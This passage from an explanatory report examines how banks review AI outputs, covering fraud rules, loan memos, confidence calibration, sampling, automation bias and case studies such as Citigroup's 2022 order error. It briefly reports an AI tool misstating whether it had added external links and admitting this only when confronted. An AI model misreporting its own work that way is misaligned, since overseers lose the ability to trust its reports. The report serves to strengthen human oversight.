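The analysts send the rule back, and the agent limits it to cards whose owner's phone number changed that week. The new version would have stopped 320 payments, of which 240 were fraudulent. The bank would catch 60 fewer frauds but avoid stopping legitimate payments from 1,620 customers. Choosing between the two versions requires a judgment about what customers should put up with, which calculation can't settle.

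Approving rules is a good way to find pattern errors, because analysts see each rule's effect on thousands of payments at once. They could notice, for example, that most of the blocked customers live in one district. But they can't catch mistakes in individual cases, such as a blocked payment from a customer who really did get a new phone number and then bought a laptop. That customer needs a quick way to have the payment released. Approved rules also need monitoring, because fraudsters change their methods and a rule that worked in March may block mostly genuine customers by June.

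Approval also takes time, during which the fraud continues. For an urgent threat, a bank could let a proposed rule take effect for a few hours while the analysts examine it. This would be reasonable for a rule that only blocks payments, but not for one that exempts payments from existing checks, because the money might be gone before the analysts finish.

The evidence that the agent reduced fraud is weak. The Financial Stability Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20%. CommBank more cautiously credits its fraud detection technology as a whole with a role in the fall. The figure compares the second half of 2025 with the second half of 2024. The April announcement gives no launch date for the agent, so it may have been in use for only part of the later period. CommBank also did not publish how many proposed rules the analysts rejected or changed, which is needed to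 judge whether their approval helps.

### The AI Approver Assistant

A small-business lender in the Financial Stability Board's draft uses an "AI Approver Assistant" that writes a preliminary proposal in 15 minutes. The assistant's extraction accuracy is only a little over 80%, so the lender needs to check the figures before relying on a proposal.

If each of ten figures in a memo had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 11% of memos would have all ten right (0.8^10). Errors probably cluster in difficult files, so the share of fully correct memos may be well above 11%, but an approver still couldn't know in advance which ones were correct.

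Checking the figures would use little of the time saved. Tracing ten figures at three minutes each takes half an hour, so the draft and the tracing together take 45 minutes instead of more than a day. A lender that skipped the tracing would save that half hour but leave the wrong figures in the memo.

Tracing is still needed despite the lender's other results. Its credit approvers found most of the generated content valuable, but valuable content can still contain a wrong number. The assistant also matched manual review at finding inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud in all test cases. The Financial Stability Board doesn't give the number of cases or the success rate of the manual review, so both methods could have found every problem or missed the same ones.

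The best place for an extra check is between extracting the figures and writing about them. Once a wrong cash flow figure is used to argue for a borrower's prospects, both the number and the argument have to be corrected. In a Hong Kong Monetary Authority trial of generative AI, one of the ten participating banks split the preparation of fraud investigation reports into extraction and writing, mainly because smaller tasks are easier to test and improve. In lending, the same split would let a program reconcile the figures before the AI starts on the narrative.

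Another bank in the programme trained a model to assess small-business loans in visible steps. In the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's illustration, the applicant's average revenue is HK$15 million against a required HK$10 million, and its debt coverage ratio is 1.4 against a required 1.2. A loan officer can quickly check both figures against the file. In the next step, the model reports no red flags in the transaction history, and the officer would have to go through the history to confirm that. Showing the steps makes traceable errors much easier to find but helps less when the model has missed something.

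A system can also send doubtful cases to a person, but only if it can detect them. One bank's model classified whether search results referred to a particular customer. It had a "not sure" option but used it poorly because its training data contained too few ambiguous cases. The bank then set an uncertainty threshold that sent such cases to compliance experts, and used their decisions to improve the model. A lender could do the same with blurred scans. The threshold could still miss a clearly printed number taken from the wrong line, because the model's uncertainty may be low.

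### Checking a financial model

A spreadsheet that forecasts a borrower's finances needs different tests from a memo because most of its errors are in formulas that the reader doesn't normally see. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, contains a checklist for AI-built models. It draws on Ian Schnoor, head of the Financial Modeling Institute, an accreditation body. Schnoor thinks AI tools first became capable of building strong financial models in February 2026 but still make mistakes that people need to check for.

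The table applies the main items to an invented forecast for the bakery.

| What to check | Possible error in the bakery's forecast | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sheets, rows and columns, and links to other files | Flour prices come from a file that the bank doesn't have | Program |
| Fixed numbers inside formulas | Sales stay at $50,000 a month whatever growth rate the user enters | Program |
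| The same formula in every period | Rent rises with inflation for 12 months and then stops | Program |
| A balance sheet that balances without a forced figure | A line called "other assets" absorbs an $8,000 gap | Program, then a person |
| Debts that don't fall below zero, and reasonable depreciation | A $60,000 oven loses $84,000 in value over seven years | Program |
| Limits on capacity | The forecast implies 1,320 loaves a day from ovens that can bake 1,200 | Person who knows the business |

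A forced figure, or *plug*, is dangerous because it defeats the usual check. Assets should equal liabilities plus owners' equity, and a workbook normally has a cell that checks this. If "other assets" is calculated as whatever makes the two sides equal, the check always passes. A reviewer can expose the plug by typing a wrong loan balance into the balance sheet. The check should then fail, but if there is a plug, "other assets" changes to absorb the error and the check still passes.

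The capacity check can catch a judgment error that the formulas don't reveal. If the bakery now sells 1,100 loaves a day, 20% growth means 1,320, which is more than its ovens can produce. The reviewer can reject the forecast without knowing why last year's sales grew. A larger oven might solve the problem, but then the model has to include its cost.

ICAEW recommends asking the AI whether it has added hidden sheets or external links, and then checking by hand. An AI tool gave Schnoor a wrong answer about links to other files and acknowledged the mistake only after being told that the links existed. The checklist also recommends rewording the request slightly and comparing the results. If they differ, something needs attention, but matching results are only weak evidence that the output is correct.

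The checklist doesn't require anyone to compare the inputs with the borrower's accounts. A workbook that starts from a cash flow of $210,000 could pass every test even if the accounts show a different figure, so the bank also needs to trace inputs to their sources. The checklist is expert advice, and ICAEW gives no figures for how many errors it catches.

### Should controls follow the technology or the authority?

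Firms and regulators also disagree about what should trigger these controls. The Financial Stability Board's June draft applies its practices to all AI and adds further measures for generative AI and agents, such as an individual identifier for each agent. Certavixx Technologies argued that the type of technology is the wrong basis for them. Its example is a single AI model that summarises research for staff, recommends loans to a human underwriter, and makes payments for the treasury department. A poor summary usually does far less damage than a wrong payment.

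Controls based on the type of technology could add needless checks to the summaries while missing an older program that moves money. The fee rule that overcharges 60,000 accounts, for instance, may not use any AI. Firms could also avoid such controls by renaming a system, which Certavixx Technologies calls "classification arbitrage". A vendor might call its payment software a "workflow tool" so that nobody treats it as an agent.

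Certavixx Technologies would base controls on the authority a firm gives the system, the harm it could do, whether the firm could reverse its actions, which other systems it can reach and how fast an error would spread. It also wants some requirements that strength elsewhere can't offset. A firm with excellent data governance would still fail these requirements if its AI had unrestricted access to customers' money or if nobody had tested the emergency stop.

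The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital-market firms, also wants rules that don't depend on the technology used, but with more freedom for firms. It accepts that some controls are particularly relevant to generative AI and agents, because these can invent facts or take unexpected actions. It opposes wording that would require human oversight for every use. For low-risk internal tools, it suggests automatic alerts and comparisons with other models instead of manual reviews that add nothing.

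GFMA's members would pay for stricter controls, while Certavixx could benefit from demand for them. Because these interests conflict, the two respondents' agreement that approval before launch is not enough is more persuasive than either's position alone. Thomas W, who responded as an individual, proposed testing whether each action an agent takes was within its authority and scope, and whether evidence from outside the system supports the action. For the bakery's loan, the approved amount in the bank's own records would be such evidence, but a log entry written by the agent would not.

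A bank can predict some of an AI tool's errors from its technology that it couldn't predict from the tool's authority alone. A scoring model and a memo assistant may both have authority only to recommend a loan, but only the memo assistant can invent a personal guarantee. The bank therefore needs to know the technology to choose the right tests. The tool's authority should determine how strict the tests are and who has to approve the result. On this view, Certavixx is right to base strictness on authority, but a single set of controls for each level of authority would miss errors specific to one technology.

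Authority is also hard to measure. The memo assistant has no formal authority, because the credit manager decides, but if managers accept 99% of its recommendations unchanged, it may in effect determine who gets a loan. The high acceptance rate could mean that the memos are very good or that managers have stopped reading them. The bank would have to re-examine some of the accepted memos before classifying the assistant as low-authority.

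## How many outputs to review

Reviewing all 4,000 memos costs the invented bank $160,000 a month. Review is worth the money for some memos, but for others the expected loss from an error is smaller than the cost of looking for it.

### A cost rule for one memo

Take a single memo. Let *p* be the chance that it contains a material error, *d* the detection rate and *L* the average loss from an uncaught error. A review then prevents an expected loss of p·d·L. It costs *c* in working time. There is also a chance of 1 − p that the memo is sound, and reviewers wrongly change a share *a* of sound memos at a cost of *F* each. The bank should review the memo if:

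*p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·F*

For an ordinary memo, the left side is 0.05 × 0.70 × $5,000 = $175. The right side is $40 + 0.95 × 0.02 × $500 = $49.50. Each review therefore gains the bank $125.50 on average, or $502,000 a month for all 4,000 memos. The two sides are equal when p is about 1.4%, so the bank should review every memo unless the AI's error rate falls by more than two thirds.

Suppose the bank also renews small, well-secured loans. Only 1% of these memos contain a material error, and an uncaught one costs $2,000 on average. A review prevents $14 of expected loss and costs $49.90, so the bank would lose about $36 on each review. It should review only a sample of these loans, to check that the error rate is still low. The break-even rate for these loans is about 3.5%, because each error costs less.

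*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for figures that software reads from financial documents. Under its rule, a person checks a figure if its chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after the check. If reviewers catch a share d of errors and introduce none, r equals p(1 − d) and the condition becomes p·d·L > c, which is the bank's rule without false alarms.

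*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes, for simplicity, that reviewers are always right. If the bank assumed this too, it would calculate a break-even error rate of 0.8% instead of the 1.4% that accounts for reviewers' mistakes, and it would pay for many reviews that cost more than they save.

If reviewers don't have time for every memo that passes the test, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends taking the cases with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the most likely to be wrong. Reviewing a large loan with a 3% chance of a $20,000 error gives a net saving of $370, compared with $21 for a small loan with a 10% chance of a $1,000 error. Spending half an hour on one memo also delays the others, and *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of that delay to the review threshold. If each review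 caused $30 of delay elsewhere, the bank's break-even rate would rise from 1.4% to 2.3%.

The bank can also vary how long each review takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance that an error is still missed shrinks by the same proportion every minute. On that assumption, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors in 30 minutes would catch about 80% in 40. The extra ten minutes would cost about $13 and prevent about $25 of expected losses.

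Lijo's model also implies that a better AI mostly saves reviewers time. As the AI improves, well-informed reviewers shorten their checks and let through as many errors as before, until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo's experiment used an AI reviewer, so whether people behave this way is an open question.

### What the rule leaves out

*L* is an average, so it can hide rare, very large losses. An average of $2,000 could mean that every error costs $2,000, or that one error in a thousand costs $2 million and the rest cost nothing. The rule treats both cases alike, but a small bank might not survive the $2 million loss. The bank should therefore estimate *L* separately for its largest loans, and it may want to review every loan above a certain amount regardless of the rule.

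The rule also counts only the bank's losses. If wrongly refusing the plumber's $3,000 loan costs the bank $300 in interest, then at a 5% error rate a review prevents $10.50 of expected loss and costs about $50. The bank could include the plumber's lost contracts in *L*, but it would have to put a price on them. It may be simpler to have a person review every refusal that could take away someone's livelihood. Where the law requires human review, the bank has to provide it even if each review costs more than it saves.

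Finally, the bank can only estimate *p* from memos that people have already checked, and an estimate that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. In Lijo's model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold can lose 33 minutes per task, including the time others later spend on the missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only seven. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked drafts with nine figures each. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate.

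### Sorting by the model's confidence

The 5% error rate is also an average, and a bank that knew which memos were more likely to contain errors could focus its review on those. Many systems give a confidence score with each answer. If the scores were calibrated, so that 98% of the answers with a score of 98% were right, the bank would review ordinary memos that scored below 98.6% and the safer renewals that scored below about 96.5%.

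Good sorting can save a lot of work. In a finance test in *Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on estimating the uncertainty of language models, the less confident half of the answers contained 83% of the errors. If the bank's scores worked equally well, its 200 monthly errors would be distributed like this:

| Memos | Material errors | Error rate | Net gain from reviewing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident half (2,000) | 166 | 8.3% | $483,000 |
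| More confident half (2,000) | 34 | 1.7% | $19,000 |

Reviewing the more confident half would still be worth slightly more than it costs, so a bank short of reviewers could reasonably skip it and save 1,000 hours a month. But if the confidence scores didn't predict errors, each half would contain 100 errors, and skipping one would cost the bank $251,000 a month.

A model's own confidence scores are often inaccurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they answered only 79% of the questions correctly. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. A bank that relied on these scores would therefore tend to trust the model too much on hard files, where the model needs help.

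Models can also be overconfident when they read financial documents. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of estimating confidence. The simplest was to ask the model how sure it was, and 87% to 94% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 80% by this method. The five models were fairly small and answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, depending on the test. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but that alone wouldn't make the remaining errors easier to find.

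Researchers at the Singaporean bank OCBC compared models' confidence in fields the models had read from invoices and order forms (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Perception, Layout, and Validation*). A correct field had higher confidence than an incorrect one only 54% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To keep errors to at most 10% of the unreviewed fields, a bank would have to review at least 93% of all fields.

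In one example, a model had to find the date of a broadcasting order and instead gave the date the page was printed. Its confidence was 99.5%, which was in a sense justified because the printed date was perfectly legible, but the model had misidentified which date to read. Asking again rarely exposes such a consistent mistake, and rewording the question may not help either. In a small test of yes-or-no facts, *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) found no clear sign that small changes to the input affected models' processing more for confident errors than for confident correct answers.

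Evidence from outside the model's answer works better. Jin and colleagues combined the model's confidence with the legibility of the text, the usual position of each field on similar pages, and another model's answer. This gave the misread date a score of only 8%. With the same 10% limit on errors, a bank could skip human review for 49% to 72% of the fields. Kumar (2026) also combined several signals in *Beyond Logprobs* and reached 99.1% accuracy among the most confident fields, though the test set contained only 267 fields.

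These limits apply to single fields, so they are too loose for a loan memo, which contains many figures. At a stricter limit of 5%, the share of fields that Jin and colleagues could skip fell to between 28% and 68%.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) applied an even stricter standard, an error rate of at most 1%, to six kinds of document work from regulated finance. When the tools didn't state their confidence, reviewers had no way to sort the outputs and had to check everything. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, reviewers had to check 49%. Ahuja set each confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would have to set a threshold on past work and apply it to future work. The error rate exceeded 1% in 3 of 20 set-ups, so a firm can't assume its own threshold will hold.

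The benefit also depended on the task. In summaries of long documents, confidence was rarely noticeably higher for correct statements than for wrong ones. For the bakery's memo, confidence might therefore help find a misread cash flow but would probably do little to expose an unjustified growth forecast.

A bank that exempts high-confidence outputs from review should still check a random sample of them, or it will never see the errors among them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a simulation of payment errors in the main US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 states or other jurisdictions met the target error rate by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary reviews, which also covered unflagged cases, raised the number to 25.

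### What a random sample can show

Reviewing a random sample does little to catch errors in the memos outside it, but it can show whether those memos need review. Suppose reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen memos and find no material error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 memos would be about 5% (0.99^300). The bank can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

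If reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Stricter standards therefore require much larger samples. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 cases without an error, nearly three quarters of the bank's monthly volume.

This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch 70%, 300 clean reviews show only that the rate of errors they would notice is below 1%. The true rate could be as high as about 1.4% (1% ÷ 0.7). That is also the break-even rate for ordinary memos, so even a sample with no detected errors would barely justify ending full review. The bank also needs to know that its reviewers catch 70%, which it can measure by planting known errors among the memos.

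The bank can't reasonably expect an error-free sample from the safer renewals. Even with a true error rate of 1%, reviewers who catch 70% of errors would find none in 300 memos only about 12% of the time. The bank needs to know whether the true rate is below 3.5%, the point at which full review becomes worth its cost. If reviewers find two errors in 300 memos, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3.0%, so the bank can carry on sampling. With three errors the limit rises to about 3.7%, and the bank should draw a larger sample or review every renewal until it knows more. It should choose these cut-offs before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to explain away a third error.

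The 300 memos also have to be reasonably independent. Lonkar warns that pages from one statement, or invoices that share a supplier's template, can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose the sample covers clients of only 30 accountants, each of whom uses one standard form, and the AI either reads a form correctly every time or misreads it every time. The 300 clean memos then show that the AI read 30 forms correctly, from which the bank can conclude only that it misreads less than about 10% of forms. The bank would learn more from fewer memos spread across more accountants.

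### When a second reviewer helps

One reviewer per memo catches 70% of the 200 monthly errors and lets 60 through. If a second reviewer also caught 70%, independently of the first, 18 would remain. But if the second reviewer missed 80% of the errors that the first one missed, 48 would remain.

A second review of every memo costs about $200,000 a month, including the cost of false alarms. An independent reviewer would catch 42 more errors and prevent $210,000 in losses, which is barely worth the money. If the second reviewer is so similar to the first that they catch only 12 more, the review would prevent just $60,000 in losses and would be worth its cost only for loans where an error costs more than about $17,000.

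Two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. If 100 of the 200 errors are easy, with a 95% chance of detection, and 100 are hard, with a 45% chance, one reviewer still misses 60 on average. About 30 errors get past both reviewers, instead of the 18 expected if every error had the same 70% chance of detection. The overlap grows if both reviewers had the same training, or if the second checks less carefully after seeing the first one's signature.

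Citibank's mistaken payment to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in August 2020 went through three people and involved no AI. The bank administered a loan to Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its software required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account. The federal district court in New York found that staff changed only one of the three fields specified in the bank's manual for redirecting the principal. The employee who entered the payment, the colleague who checked it and the manager who gave final approval all believed that changing one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but that would have been true of the interest payment too.

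Citibank sent lenders nearly $900 million. Some returned about $385 million, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021 the district court let them keep it, under a New York doctrine that can protect creditors who are mistakenly paid money they are owed. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), more than two years after the payment.

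If three people each had an independent 30% chance of missing such an error, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. The three approvers at Citibank shared a false belief about the software, so the additional approvals gave little protection against this mistake. A rule requiring several approvals can therefore fail even when everyone follows it. The case doesn't show how often approvers make the same mistake, because errors that a second or third approver stops don't end up in court.

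Anyone could have caught the mistake by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million of interest due, even without knowing anything about the three fields. The invented bank can apply the same idea to its largest loans. Before opening the memo, the second reviewer could work out from the bakery's accounts how much the bakery can afford to borrow, then compare that amount with the recommendation. Someone who starts with the memo is more likely to accept its growth forecast, as the first reviewer may have done.

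## Genuine review and nominal approval

The invented bank's figures are based on an assumption that reviewers catch 70% of material errors. The actual rate depends on how reviewers use the half hour they have for each memo. One reviewer traces the bakery's cash flow to its tax return and asks why sales grew last year, while another scrolls to the end and clicks "approve". In both cases, the file records the same details, namely a name, a date and the version of the memo.

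*Genuine review* is an examination by someone who has the ability to find a material error, the authority to stop or change the output, and an incentive to do so. Ability requires knowledge, time and access to the borrower's documents. Authority means the reviewer can send the memo back, not just attach a comment that the credit manager may never open. The incentive disappears if the bank counts how many memos each reviewer finishes and treats every challenge as a delay. *Nominal approval*, or rubber-stamping, is sign-off without real examination. An unchanged memo isn't evidence of nominal approval, because a genuine review of a sound memo can leave it unchanged.

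The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, draws a similar distinction, calling human oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions. According to *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reviewers also need enough information to evaluate a decision and the freedom to override it without fear of repercussions. A bank can provide both in advance, but it has to measure results to find out whether review improves decisions.

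Nominal approval can also be unfair to the reviewer. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer lending through expert interviews and roundtable discussions. They warn against adding a person to an automated process mainly so that somebody is liable for its decisions, and argue that nobody should be liable for an outcome they lack the means to influence.

### Four premises behind human review

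The argument that human review makes AI outputs safe has four premises:

1. The reviewer looks at the part of the output that contains the error.
2. The reviewer can recognise the error.
3. The reviewer is free to act on it.
4. The correction improves the decision.

Review helps with an error only if the reviewer looks at the relevant passage, recognises the error and acts on it, so moderate weaknesses at each step compound quickly. Suppose reviewers look at the relevant passage for 90% of errors, recognise 85% of the errors they look at, and act on 92% of those they recognise. They then catch 70% of all errors (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.92). If they are so busy that they look at only half of the relevant passages, they catch 39%, which for 200 errors a month means 78 instead of 140. More expertise couldn't make up for this, because even reviewers who recognised every error they looked at would catch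 only 46%.

A detection rate doesn't measure whether corrections improve decisions. A reviewer may rightly reject the bakery's 20% growth forecast but replace it with a 20% decline, and the bank would then turn away a borrower who could have repaid a smaller loan.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent scrutiny, and it can affect even diligent reviewers. When 5% of memos contain a material error, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. At 15 memos a day, a reviewer encounters a material error about every 1.3 working days. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, this would happen about once every 13 working days. Checking would take the same effort each day, but the reviewer would rarely find an error.

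Reviewers also get no feedback on the errors they miss. If the bank lends the bakery too much, the loan may take two years to fail, and by then nobody is likely to tell the person who approved the memo. Reviewers who have stopped checking therefore get the impression that the memos are always right.

A more accurate AI can make people worse at reviewing its output. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened résumés less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much and, in Dell'Acqua's phrase, fell "asleep at the wheel". In June, Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that banks have begun to worry about the same thing.

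Suppose a new version of the memo assistant reduces the error rate from 5% to 2%, or from 200 faulty memos a month to 80. If reviewers still caught 70% of them, the bank would miss 24 faulty memos a month instead of 60. If reviewers relaxed and caught only 40%, it would miss 48 and lose two thirds of the improvement. If they caught less than 25%, it would miss more than it did with the old version.

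### Citigroup's 711 warnings

People can also stop examining warnings from ordinary software. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's order, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm, describes what happened at each control.

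| Control | What people saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value field | −58,000,000 | The trader saw the expected number and continued |
| Warning window | 18 of 711 warnings, unless the trader scrolled | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it; automatic blocks stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | A total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Monitoring desk | 284 alerts about large orders | Nobody escalated them |
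| Separate risk system | A short position of $800 million and rising, instead of a long position of about $1.1 billion | The trader recognised the error and cancelled the order |

Further automatic limits suspended most of the remaining orders once trading began. The trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

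The trader checked the size of the order, but the number on the screen was misleading. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a price of −1. The displayed value was the trader's own typing error with a minus sign, so checking it couldn't reveal the mistake. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

The warning window failed in a different way. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The trader could dismiss the other 646 together without reading them. One of those 646 should have shown the basket's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the software couldn't find the figure. The next window showed the total, which was more than 3,000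 times the intended amount.

The monitoring staff had authority to act but little reason to expect a problem. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually monitored clients' orders. While European share prices fell, that desk called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. Software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts for a second team, whose email about the incident arrived 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

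A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order without anyone having to notice the error. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the London desk introduced a $4 billion limit eleven days after the error. A hard limit is the best remedy for an absurdly large number, but it wouldn't stop a trader who typed $85 million instead of $58 million, and a bank can't write one for most judgment errors in a loan memo.

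### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to test what people do with an AI's advice. About half worked in banking and half in human resources. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the design.

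The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could return any amount to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

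In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at the sums or how much the applicant had repaid. The researchers randomly assigned them to get no AI advice (460 people), advice from a fair model (474) or advice from a generic model (477). Those who got advice saw each applicant's grades, overall and for individual characteristics, and knew which kind of model the advice came from.

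The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives the results of the professionals' choices and the results they would have achieved by always following the advice.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| If bankers had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
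| Sums solved by people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If recruiters had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Access to the AI hardly changed the results, although following its advice would have improved them. The bankers with generic advice gave up an average of 10 points on each 100-point loan by using their own judgment. The true loss was probably smaller, because the researchers trained the models on the same applicants whom the professionals later judged, which likely made the advice better than it would have been for new applicants.

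The professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice, and to about the same extent whether or not the AI was fair. The Commission's two public summaries can seem to disagree because each gives only part of this result. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from an AI whether or not it was fair, but not how often they followed either kind. According to the conference paper, even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

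The advice still had some influence. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI, which favoured men, reversed it, mainly among male professionals, and also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for Germans. Overall, the professionals followed the advice too little to benefit from its accuracy, but enough for the generic AI to make their choices more discriminatory.

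Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The bank's reviewers may not be as sceptical. In the experiment, disagreeing with the AI took one click, the same as agreeing. A reviewer who disagrees with a finished memo has to find the error, correct it and explain the change, so approving it is much easier.

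The task also gave the professionals little chance to use their expertise. Nobody can judge well from age, education and income how many sums a stranger will solve, and the professionals without AI did no better than chance. Those with AI were completely free to override it but had no good basis for doing so. Credit analysts with a full set of accounts should do better.

Real employees may feel less free to override an AI than the participants in an experiment. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. With only 13 volunteers, the interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that permission to override an AI isn't enough if employees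 believe their managers want them to agree with it.

### When bankers disagree with a credit model

Yang and colleagues tested bankers on a task closer to their work. In September 2021, 27 bankers at a large German savings bank assessed real personal loans from a lending platform. The researchers already knew which borrowers had defaulted. Each banker rated ten loans and recommended whether to invest in each, then saw an AI model's risk rating and could revise both answers. A correct recommendation could earn the banker €10.

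The bankers moved closer to the AI after seeing its rating, but 30% of their final recommendations still differed from the AI's. Their recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the only choices were to invest or not, exactly one side was right in each disagreement, so a 3-point gap means the bankers were right and the AI wrong in about 13.5% of all cases, and the reverse in about 16.5%. The bankers were therefore right in about 45% of their disagreements with the AI, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

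The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so these were not quite overrides in the usual sense. They also had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. But a loan officer who has visited a borrower's bakery may know that its largest customer is about to leave, which no model could infer from last year's tax return. Züger and colleagues identify handling special cases as a separate role for people in automated lending, and overrides have the best chance of improving a decision in these cases.

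The bank could use this distinction in its rules. To override the memo's recommendation, a reviewer would have to name either an error in the memo or a relevant fact that the AI didn't have. The reviewer could cite the customer's departure, for example, but not a feeling that the business is risky. Such a rule would exclude some good hunches, so the bank should let reviewers escalate a case when they can't yet justify an override.

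### What a banker's involvement does for customers

In the second part of the experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the advice to customers who visited two of the bank's branches in the autumn of 2021. The customers received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, once before and once after receiving advice. A lottery selected who would be paid according to one of their decisions. Some customers received the AI's advice, and others received the advice of a banker working with the AI. A third group also received the joint advice, but the researchers told them it came from a banker alone.

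Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone, after adjustment for differences between the customers and the loans. On the four loans for which the two kinds of advice were identical, customers followed the joint advice in 79% of decisions and the AI's in 68%. The banker's involvement had a clear effect only on riskier loans. Customers followed the advice about as often when they believed it came from a banker alone, so the combination of banker and AI was probably not what persuaded them.

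The customers' final payoffs were also about 45% higher with joint advice than with AI advice. The researchers calculated this from the logarithms of the payoffs, which gives great weight to near-total losses, so the difference in average payoffs in euros may have been much smaller. The comparison included only 87 customers.

The joint advice and the AI's advice were each right about seven of the ten loans, so the banker's involvement didn't improve accuracy. It still helped customers by making them more willing to take advice that was usually right. In a follow-up online experiment, this willingness appeared to come mainly from emotional trust, not from a belief that the banker improved the predictions.

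The same trust would be harmful if the advice were poor. Suppose a banker's name leads customers to follow the advice in 15 more of every 100 decisions, whether it is right or wrong. If 70% of the advice is right, 10 or 11 of those decisions improve and 4 or 5 get worse. If 40% is right, 6 improve and 9 get worse. A bank that puts a banker's name on advice the banker hasn't examined gains its customers' trust without giving them the protection they expect.

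### Ways to make review more effective

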